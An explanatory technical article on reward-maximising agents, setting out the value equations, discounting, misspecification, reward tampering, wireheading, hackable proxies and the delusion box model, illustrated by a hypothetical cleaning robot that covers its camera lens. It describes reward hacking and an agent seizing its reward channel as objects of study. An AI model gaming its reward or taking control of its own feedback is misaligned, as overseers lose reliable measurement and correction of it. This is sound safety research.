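# Reward-maximising agents with bounded utility and geometric discounting: how the reward signal is misspecified or hijacked

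## What is a reward-maximising agent, in formal terms?

A reward-maximising agent receives a number, the reward, with each observation of its surroundings, and chooses its actions to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of worked examples. This appeals to designers because they can often recognise a good result without being able to specify the steps that lead to it. But the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants. A scoring rule can work as written and still score the wrong thing, which is called misspecification. The agent can also interfere with the process that produces the score, which is called reward tampering. Tampering that sets the received number directly is called wireheading, a term that Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*,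 traces to laboratory rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

Much of the theory concerns an idealised agent that weighs every possible future before each action, which makes it far more capable than anything an engineer could build. In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, what such an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations, and Hibbard restated their definitions compactly a year later. The idealisation is useful because when the agent does something its designer would hate, poor learning or failure to look ahead cannot be the explanation.

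The example is a hypothetical cleaning robot. At every time step, a camera scores the floor with a number between 0 and 1. Cleaning earns the robot 0.8 per step. If it covers the lens, the camera's software returns 1 at every step, although the floor stays dirty and the designer would have given 0. Figures calculated for this example are arithmetic, not findings from the literature.

### The loop and the value equations

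Hibbard's agent and its environment take turns in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent sends an action a and the environment returns an observation o, both from finite sets. The history h is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and |h| is its number of steps. ha is h followed by the action a, and hao is ha followed by the observation o.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior, ρ, which gives a probability to every candidate environment, and each candidate is a computer program that turns a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations. The probability of a whole history is then the total prior weight of the programs that would have produced exactly those observations in response to those actions. From this follows a prediction. In Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the probability of observing o after ha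 is the weight of hao divided by the summed weights of all the histories that could have come next:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σₒ′ ρ(hao′)

The agent needs no separate rule for learning, because any program that fails to reproduce what happened drops out of the sum and the remaining programs determine the predictions. Two programs might agree about the cleaning robot's world except that a covered lens scores 1 in one and 0 in the other. Both reproduce every history in which the lens stays clear, so ordinary cleaning never changes their relative weights, but a single step with the lens covered eliminates the one that gave the wrong score.

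Two further ingredients complete the agent. The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The discount function w gives a weight to utility according to how many steps ahead it lies; its weights must have a finite sum, and Hibbard notes that the usual choice is geometric, w(k) = γᵏ with γ between 0 and 1. The value of a possible future, seen from time t, then satisfies two equations:

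vₜ(h) = w(|h| − t) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

The upper equation gives the value of a history that ends with an observation, when it is the agent's turn. It adds the history's utility, weighted for its distance from the present, to the value of the best next action. The lower equation gives the value after the agent has acted but before the environment responds. It averages the values of the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. Each equation uses the other, so calculating a single value involves a tree of all possible futures. Hibbard compares the calculation to chess, with the maximum as the agent's move and the average as the environment's reply. At each real step, the agent sets t to |h| + 1, calculates vₜ(ha) for every action and takes the action with the highest value.

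Geometric discounting gives full weight to the utility that immediately follows the action, weight γ to the next, and weight γ² to the one after that. Hibbard's 2015 book writes this more briefly as v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha), where multiplying by γ at each step produces the same powers.

Exploration needs no extra term either. The tree includes what the agent will have seen by the time it makes later choices, so an action that settles an open question can be worth taking because it improves those choices. The agent will give up immediate utility for information, but no more than it expects the information to add to its future utility.

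### Reward as a special case of utility

So far u could be any function of histories. To obtain the reward-maximising agent, Ring and Orseau split each observation into two parts, ordinary information about the world and a reward r between 0 and 1, and they set the utility of a history equal to the latest reward in it:

u(h) = r₍|h|₎

The rest of the definition stays the same. Under geometric discounting, the value becomes the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by the appropriate power of γ. Other choices of u give agents that seek a fixed goal or accurate predictions, and these agents have their own problems.

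The reward channel is the part of the observation that carries r, together with the devices and people that produce it. For the cleaning robot, it consists of the lens, the image sensor, the scoring software and the link to the robot. The equations contain no separate symbol for the reward channel. The lens and the floor are both features of whatever program generates the observations, and both matter to the value because they affect r. The agent's formal definition lacks the distinction an engineer would make between the task and the instrument that measures it.

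Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the best-known member of the family, in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where utility is the sum of future rewards (which the paper calls credits). AIXI results from a prior that gives a program |q| bits long a weight of 2 to the power −|q|, so simple worlds start out more likely than complicated ones. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no other agent gets more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by that prior, though another agent may get more in a particular environment. AIXI itself is not computable, so no computer can run it. It also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments. Hibbard adds that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, since it starts without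 any specific knowledge of the Earth.

The arguments about the reward channel do not depend on these peculiarities. As Hibbard points out, Ring and Orseau reason about the general agent, with any prior ρ. They assume only that utility is the received reward and that the agent maximises the expected sum of that reward.

It is also disputed whether reward can express every goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received number. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the theorems that turn preferences into reward sums typically assume a Markov environment, where the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. This assumption may not hold for an agent that works from whole histories. They therefore treat AIXI as a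 model only of agents that maximise an external reward signal, and extend the mathematics to utility functions in general.

### What the bound and the discount do

Since no utility exceeds 1, the discounted sum is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This limit requires both the discount and the bound on utility. Without the discount, a reward of 0.8 at every step and a reward of 1 at every step would both sum to infinity, so the agent could not rank them. If rewards were unbounded, a reward that doubled at every step would make the sum infinite for any discount factor above one half. Some papers rescale the sum. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), for example, multiplies it by 1 − γ so that values lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do. This does not change the order of the options.

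Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Kim and Lee define an effective horizon as the number of steps after which later rewards can contribute at most a chosen fraction of the maximum value. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of one per cent, it is 459 steps. The drawback, as Hutter pointed out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), is that every such horizon is too short for some task.

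The choice of 0 as the minimum reward can affect an agent's behaviour. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing observations after a while, and the standard value function counts no reward after that point. Part of the literature interprets this ending as death, which makes death worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment in which the agent can either take a reward of 1 safely at every step or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance of termination each time. With weights that halve at every step, the safe policy is worth 1 and the greedy one 2/3. An agent never gains by ending the interaction when rewards run from 0 to 1, but it can when they are negative, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin and colleagues on the suicidal behaviour that results. They also caution that they know of no strong argument for interpreting the ending as death.

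The discount is geometric for a different reason, which is to keep the agent's preferences consistent over time. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather take $100 immediately than $110 the next day. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this example and characterises exactly which discount functions avoid such reversals. An agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it later gives to rewards are a constant multiple of the weights it gave earlier, over the times that both cover. If the weights depend only on how far ahead a reward lies, moving one step forward in time shifts the list of weights by one place. The shifted list must be a constant multiple of the old one, so each weight must be the same fraction of the weight before it, which is geometric discounting.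 The economist Robert Strotz had proved a version of this in 1955. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) contains the same result and contrasts geometric discounting with hyperbolic discounting, which fits the reversals people show in experiments.

A time-inconsistent agent can end up earning nothing. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can move right for no reward or move up to collect a single reward, which grows the longer the agent waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third. One agent values the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. It moves right, planning to collect 2/3 at the next step. At that step, waiting again offers a larger reward, so the agent keeps moving right and never collects. An agent with geometric discounting carries out its original plan.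 At γ = 0.99, it moves right eight times and then collects the reward (nine times would be equally good).

This matters for work on reward tampering because Ring and Orseau give their reward agent such a window, with weight 1 on every step up to m steps ahead and weight 0 beyond, and the window moves forward with the agent. They say their discussion also holds for more general computable horizon functions. The difference doesn't change the cleaning robot's preference, because over a window of n steps honest work is worth 0.8n and a covered lens is worth n, which is more for every n. A fixed lifetime, in which the agent counts rewards up to a set date and ignores later ones, is also consistent, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts it for that reason, but someone has to choose the date in advance. Geometric discounting doesn't need such a date,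 and Lattimore and Hutter mention that γ can naturally be read as the chance of surviving each step. At γ = 0.99, the robot would face a one per cent risk of ending at every step, so its expected life would be 100 steps, which is also the upper limit on its value.

### Intended reward and received reward

If honest work earns 0.8 at every step, its value v satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.99v, which gives v = 80. If the robot keeps the lens covered forever, it earns 1 at every step, so v = 1 + 0.99v, which gives v = 100. We assume that the camera is accurate while the robot works honestly, so the designer would also have given 0.8 at each of those steps.

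| Policy | Received per step | Intended per step | Value of received reward | Value of intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 | 80 |
| Cover the lens for good | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that knows both options, and can cover the lens without losing any reward, covers it. The received reward is the number that reaches the agent. The intended reward is the score the designer would give to what really happened, and it does not appear in the value equations. Replacing the zero in the table with any other figure, however low, would therefore not change the agent's choice. The definition requires the agent only to maximise received reward, and 100 is more than 80, so the robot has not misunderstood its instructions or planned badly.

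*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) adds the designer's true utility function to the formalism. This function is defined over the states the world actually passes through, while the agent's utility depends only on actions and observations. To compare the two, the paper uses the expected true utility given the agent's history. Misalignment is the expected absolute difference between that value and the agent's utility, under the agent's actual behaviour. Leaving aside a rescaling of both functions, the robot's misalignment is 0 while it cleans and 100 once it covers the lens permanently, although the reward rule is the same in both cases. A robot that cannot reach its lens therefore counts as perfectly aligned, so good conduct under observation may reflect what the robot can reach more than how it is rewarded.

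Hibbard draws a related contrast between reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from the environment and is part of the problem the agent has to solve, and the design of ethical AI, where he sees the utility function as part of the agent's definition and so part of the solution. In these terms, a designer who lets a camera determine the utility has left the most important part of the design to a piece of the environment that the agent may be able to alter.

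### Defined by reward, or trained on it

Everything above concerns an agent that maximises reward by definition. Most systems that engineers train with reinforcement learning are not defined this way, so applying the equations to them requires an argument.

A policy is a rule that turns a history into an action. In policy-gradient training, a common family of methods, a program runs the current policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The reward is used only to adjust the parameters during training, so the policy can later run without a reward signal. Suppose a designer trains a robot this way in a room where the camera is out of reach. The robot can earn reward only by cleaning, so every adjustment favours cleaning. In a room with a low camera, the planning agent of the equations would work out from its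 model of the world that covering the lens is worth 100, and would cover it. If the designer moves the trained robot to that room, the training procedure alone does not determine whether it will do the same. Its policy may contain no such calculation, and it may go on cleaning because training strengthened that behaviour. Or it may have learned to predict and pursue the camera's score, in which case it will behave much as the planner does.

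Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) made this distinction prominent. It reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task, reliably chooses reward. The test is behavioural, so a policy could pass it without explicitly representing reward. The agent defined by the value equations passes automatically. Turner strongly disagrees with the expectation that very capable trained policies will also pass, and a note added in 2023 limits the essay's scope to policy-gradient training without a model of the environment. Systems that search ahead for actions with high predicted reward fall outside that scope, and they resemble the formal agent much more closely.

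An agent can maximise reward without planning. AIXI plans, but Kim and Lee say that the dominant methods in practice learn values or policies directly from experience, and they construct a universal agent that never simulates the environment. It predicts the return that would follow each action and, apart from occasional random exploration, takes the action with the highest prediction. If the true predictor is among those it considers, its long-run performance comes arbitrarily close to optimal. This agent maximises reward because it chooses actions by their predicted reward, whereas a policy that was merely shaped by reward need not refer to reward at all.

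Everitt and Hutter admit that practical agents are rarely perfect Bayesian reasoners, but argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to that standard, so real systems may converge on it as they improve. This does not show that improving agents will come to pursue reward, because better reasoning helps an agent pursue whatever goal it already has. A robot that wants clean floors would gain from better predictions, just as one that wants high scores would.

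Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a current language model's architecture and training procedure together. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. They consider it an open question how far models fine-tuned on reward implicitly learn this kind of decision-making.

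## In what ways can the reward part from what the designer wants?

The cleaning robot's designer wants a clean floor and writes a rule that scores camera images. A sensor records each image, a program applies the rule to it, and a link delivers the score to the robot as its reward. Any of these steps can make the received reward differ from the intended one, whether or not the robot causes the difference.

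| Stage | What can go wrong | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The rule scores only the visible floor, so sweeping dirt under the sofa pays as well as removing it | Misspecification; exploiting it is reward gaming or specification gaming |
| The rule's input | The robot covers the lens, or holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of it | Reward tampering, aimed at the input |
| Sensor | Sunlight washes out the image and a dirty floor scores 1 | Sensory error |
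| Scoring program | The robot edits the program so that every image scores 1 | Reward tampering, aimed at the reward function |
| Received number | The robot overwrites the stored reward with 1 | Wireheading |

Each row is a case of reward corruption, which means any difference between intended and received reward. Corruption can also lower the reward. A smear on the lens might make a clean floor score 0.3, which would give the robot less reason to clean.

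Authors do not use these names uniformly. According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), researchers use "reward hacking", "reward gaming" or "specification gaming" for misspecified objectives, and "wireheading" or "reward tampering" for direct manipulation of the reward channel. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) traces the distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input to a 2021 paper by Tom Everitt and others. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies "wireheading" more broadly, to any manipulation of the measurement, which would include covering the lens. Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms for an agent's conduct. It covers every way an agent can increase the reward it receives while doing worse by the intended reward.

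Naming these failures separately is useful because they need different fixes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that a misspecified reward needs a better specification, while preventing manipulation of the measurement requires a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes a flawed reward signal from a learning environment with loopholes, but calls the boundary fuzzy because rewards and environment together define the task.

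The covered lens lies on that boundary. It earns reward only because the program gives a black image a score of 1, so one could blame the rule and change it to give black images 0. A photograph of a clean floor is harder to deal with. If it produces the same image as a real clean floor, no rule based only on the image can score the two differently, and the designer would have to give the rule more information. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out more generally that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the state it scores includes the effects of tampering. They therefore find the distinction between gaming and tampering somewhat imprecise.

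### The corrupt-reward decision process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put all of these failures into one model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between the states of a Markov environment. Their corrupt-reward version has six parts:

- a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1;
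- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a true reward function Ṙ, which gives each state the reward the designer intends;
- a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent observes.

The observed reward of a state is then

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The robot example needs only two states. In the first, the robot is cleaning, the true reward is 0.8, and C leaves it unchanged. In the second, the lens is covered and the true reward is 0, but C maps every true reward to 1.

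Everitt and colleagues point out that they could have listed the true and observed rewards directly and left C implicit. The model therefore specifies how far the two rewards differ in each state but not why they differ, so it can cover the four quite different examples they begin with.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a misspecified reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent it trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets over and over, timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more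 than human players. No sensor failed, and the agent did not tamper with anything. In the corrupt-reward model, the true reward in the lagoon is 0 because the boat makes no progress and loses the race, and the corruption function raises it to the score the agent observed.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps on the way to a goal, which in this case changed the optimal policy. The boat earned the bonus again on every lap. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the bonus for moving from s to s′ has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any function of the state. Successive terms cancel in the discounted sum, so over an endless run with bounded φ, only −φ(s₀) remains.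 This depends on the starting state and not on the route, so a boat would gain nothing from such a bonus by circling.

The other three examples are hypothetical. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum. In the last example, the agent receives no reward signal and infers the reward from a supervisor's behaviour. It misreads one of the supervisor's actions as a wish to stay in a particular state, and so overestimates how desirable that state is.

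The model has two restrictions that matter for the agents of the value equations. First, the agent always knows which state it is in, whereas an agent that works from histories has to infer its state from its observations. Second, the corruption function is fixed, so a given state always corrupts the reward in the same way. Covering the lens therefore fits the model only if "lens covered" counts as a separate state. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the state is hidden or when the agent can change the corruption function itself. An agent might change it, for example, by building a delusion box, a device imagined by Ring and Orseau that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

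### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its reward may be corrupt cannot work out the true reward from what it observes without some assumption about the corruption. They measure failure by regret, which is the total undiscounted true reward an agent misses up to time t compared with the best policy for the process it is actually in. An agent's worst-case regret over a class M of processes is its largest regret in any member of M.

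Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that M allows every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state s₀ and every time t,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

where the maximum runs over all policies π̌. However clever the agent, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

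The proof pairs every process with a mirror image, in which the true reward of each state is 1 minus the original. The mirror image's corruption function undoes this reversal and then applies the original corruption, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both processes. If its true rewards over t steps add up to G in the original, they add up to t − G in the mirror image, leaving out the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Let B and W be the best and worst totals that any policy can achieve in the original process. The agent's regret there is B − G. In the mirror image, the best total is t − W, so the regret is (t − W) − (t − G) = G − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is at least (B − W)/2. Choosing the process with the largest possible B − W gives the theorem, because that difference is the largest regret any policy can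 have.

In the robot's case, the true rewards in the ordinary world are 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for a covered lens. In the mirror world they are 0.2 and 1, so the designer would prefer a covered lens, but the camera's scores are the same in both worlds. Over 100 steps, a robot that always cleans has a regret of 0 in the ordinary world and 80 in the mirror world. For a robot that always covers the lens, the regrets are 80 and 0. A robot that divides its time equally has a regret of 40 in both worlds, which is the lowest regret any policy can guarantee.

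The theorem concerns worst cases, so the agent must guard against the mirror world even though any designer could rule it out at once. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes all connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are related. Their conclusion that, without assumptions, no agent can outperform a random one is stronger than the theorem, which bounds only worst-case regret and allows that regret to differ between policies by a factor of two. The theorem gives no estimate of how often reward is corrupt or how badly an agent will do in any particular world.

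### Why stronger assumptions do not rescue the standard agent

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier. They assume that the designers have made some states safe from corruption, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes. They admit that real tasks rarely give an agent this much control, but they include the assumption partly because it makes a negative result stronger. Finally, they assume that high rewards are common. For example, at least half the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, and similar limits apply at every other reward level.

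They then consider two agents that learn by updating their beliefs about which process they are in. One maximises expected observed reward, like the agent in the value equations. The other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. For any number n of risky states and any q from 2 to n, some class of processes satisfies all the assumptions and gives both agents a worst-case regret per step that approaches 1 − 1/n. With ten risky states, this limit is 0.9 out of a possible 1. For the agent that maximises true reward, the theorem also requires that its beliefs favour one state over all the others once it has visited them all, which holds for almost every choice of initial beliefs.

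For example, suppose four risky states show rewards of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and two of them may be corrupt. The agent that pursues observed reward settles in the state that shows 1. But it would see the same four rewards if that state's true reward were 1/4 and the state showing 1/4 were really worth 1. The agent would then lose 3/4 at every step forever. The agent that pursues true reward is more cautious, but it too must settle somewhere. Whichever state it prefers after seeing the four rewards, that state could truly be the worst while another is worth 1, and this requires at most two corrupt states.

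More experience does not help, because the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reward, the agent cannot check that reward from any other state. Most reinforcement learning methods can cope with random camera errors that average out to zero, because repeated measurements reveal the true score. But a covered lens returns 1 every time, so repetition only makes the robot more confident in a wrong number. Assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one would not help either, since in the boat race and the shower the true reward is zero or very low while the observed reward is high.

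A small experiment in the same paper measures how far observed reward can differ from true reward. The agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles, where ordinary tiles give a reward of 0.1, goal tiles give 0.9, and one corrupt tile shows 1 but has a true reward of 0. Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, 100 times for a million steps each, with the agent acting at random a tenth of the time. With one goal tile, its average observed reward was 0.923 and its average true reward was 0.009. With four goal tiles, the true reward was still 0.009. A version that chose actions more randomly, with higher-valued actions more likely, did slightly better, with a true reward of 0.035 for one goal tile and 0.111 for four. An ordinary learner spent its time on the corrupt tile because that tile showed a higher reward than the goal tiles.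 The same paper shows that agents can do better if they have other sources of information about reward or optimise less strictly.

### When a proxy reward is hackable

The corrupt-reward model begins with a reward that goes wrong in particular states. One can also begin with the written rule and ask whether it is ever safe to maximise a reward that only approximates the intended one. Skalse and colleagues call the approximation a proxy. They define a pair of rewards as hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

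J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected discounted sums under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the value of the proxy can never lower the value of the true reward. Ties are allowed, so one reward may rank two policies equally where the other does not.

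An unhackable pair is of little interest if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically, or if one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Maximising a trivial reward achieves nothing. It is more useful to ask whether a designer can find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward and still safe.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because leaving out one room never reverses the owner's ranking of two outcomes. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Small differences in value between rooms can matter too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5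 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner values these at 2.5 and 3.

Suppose the camera-scored robot cannot reach the lens, and the camera cannot see under the sofa. The robot has three possible policies: clean the whole floor, clean only the visible part, or do nothing. Rule A scores whether the visible floor has been cleaned. Rule B scores how spotless the visible floor is, so the robot earns more if it skips the floor under the sofa and spends that time on the visible part.

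| Policy | Intended value | Received value, rule A | Received value, rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole floor | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Clean the visible floor | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule B and the intended reward are hackable because they rank the two cleaning policies in opposite orders. Rule A never reverses the intended ranking, so it is unhackable on these three policies, and it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended reward. However, a robot that maximises rule A has no reason to choose the policy with an intended reward of 80 over the one with an intended reward of 50, since both earn 80 under rule A. Unhackability rules out a loss of intended reward only when the received reward rises, so it allows losses like this one, where the received reward stays the same.

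### Why large sets of policies always allow hacking

Rule A loses even this protection once the robot may choose at random. Suppose it cleans the whole floor with probability 3/4 and otherwise does nothing, deciding once at the start. Its intended value and received value are both 60. This is better than cleaning only the visible floor by the intended reward (60 against 50) but worse by rule A (60 against 80), so the two rewards are now hackable.

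Skalse and colleagues generalise this to policies that can remember such a choice. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Mixing these two policies with different probabilities produces every value in between. Any third policy has the same intended value as one mixture and the same received value as one mixture, but the two mixtures may differ. Cleaning the visible floor matches the mixture with probability 5/8 in intended value, but the mixture with probability 1 under rule A. Whenever the two probabilities differ, any mixture with a probability between them produces a reversal. If there are no reversals, the probabilities must agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. The argument relies only on averaging, so it should also apply to agents that work from whole histories, although the paper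 considers only finite Markov decision processes.

The paper's main theorem extends the conclusion to stationary policies, whose choices depend only on the present state. In any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. A set is open if every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in the set. The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, as do the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer assumes that training will produce only good policies, or only slightly random ones.

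The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the policy's discounted visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Policies with equal value under one reward lie on a flat surface when plotted by their visit counts, and the same holds for the other reward. If the two sets of surfaces cross, a step in the right direction raises one value and lowers the other, and an open set contains the policy this step reaches if the step is small enough. If they do not cross, the rewards rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders.

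If the available policies don't contain an open set, whether a ranking reverses depends on which policies they are. Suppose the robot can do nothing, or can mix cleaning the whole floor with cleaning the visible floor in any proportion. This set is infinite, but every mixture earns 80 under rule A and is worth between 50 and 80 to the designer, so no ranking reverses. Letting the robot mix whole-floor cleaning with doing nothing was enough to reverse a ranking under the same rule.

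For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues offered a proof that every reward R₁ has a non-trivial partner R₂ such that the two are unhackable but not equivalent, as long as at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this condition is too weak and corrected it. The result holds for any environment and any R₁ if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

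A set of two policies shows why the correction is necessary. If a second reward ranks them in the same order as the first, the two rewards are equivalent. If it ranks them in the opposite order, the rewards are hackable, and if it ranks them equally, it is trivial. These are also the only options for a larger set whose visit counts lie on a line, because one number then determines the direction of every comparison. If the visit counts are not on a line, one can change the first reward, R₁, gradually towards its opposite and stop when a strict preference first becomes a tie. The tie means the resulting reward is not equivalent to R₁, but no preference has reversed, and the path can be chosen so that the reward is not trivial.

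This result covers all deterministic policies in a finite environment, since there are only finitely many. But it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The construction starts from the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy has been unable to write down. The resulting proxy also may not be useful, since, like rule A, it may rank a good policy and a much worse one equally.

### From a possible reversal to an actual failure

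The theorem about open sets proves that a harmful trade-off exists, but it doesn't prove that an agent will find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts any reversal, however small. It also counts policies with a high true value and a low proxy value, which an agent maximising the proxy is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

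The empirical evidence that Skalse and colleagues cite is mixed. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A good record early in training is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues also note that, as of 2022, practitioners had usually avoided reward hacking with some care.

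They nevertheless caution designers who want a reward to specify only a narrow task. If the true reward represents everything people care about, a reward for clean floors is a proxy for it, and by the theorem the pair will be hackable. In practice, they think designers can limit the policies available to the agent, limit how hard it optimises, or stop relying on reward maximisation.

A later definition is based on what optimisation actually produces. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that earlier work lacked a formal definition that captures realistic cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version in which the designer has a reference policy, and the proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy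 earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

The cleaning robot meets it when the reference policy is honest cleaning, with some steps going better than others so that the scores vary around 0.8. The camera is accurate throughout, so its scores correlate perfectly with the intended reward. A robot that maximises those scores and can reach the lens will still cover it, which reduces the intended value from 80 to 0. The correlation holds only in situations that arise during honest cleaning, and these never include a covered lens.

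## When does the agent take over its reward channel, and what does it do then?

So far we have assumed that the cleaning robot can cover its lens immediately, without giving up any reward or risking failure. A real takeover might take time or fail, and the robot's owner might later reverse it. Whether an agent that maximises received reward seizes its reward channel depends on these conditions, and the risk of reversal also affects what it does afterwards.

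### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model the takeover with a delusion box that sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which is called the inner environment. For the robot, the inner environment includes the floor and the camera. The box applies a function d to each observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts: a program that the box runs as d, and an ordinary action, such as sweeping, that affects the inner environment. Until the agent reprograms the box, d leaves every observation unchanged.

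The box stands for any shortcut that gives the agent control of its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward. Ring and Orseau consider such shortcuts likely because an agent in the real world will have much control over its immediate surroundings. They also assume, for simplicity, that the inner environment cannot access the program in the box.

The reward agent's best program passes on the ordinary information and replaces the reward with 1. A robot with this program still sees the dirty floor. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information about the world. (Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would have to falsify that information as well.)

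The agent does not know at the start whether a box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it does not use it. Ring and Orseau compare the average reward per step with and without the box:

value of using the box > P · 1

value of not using it < P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄)

The agent therefore uses the box if P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

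P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

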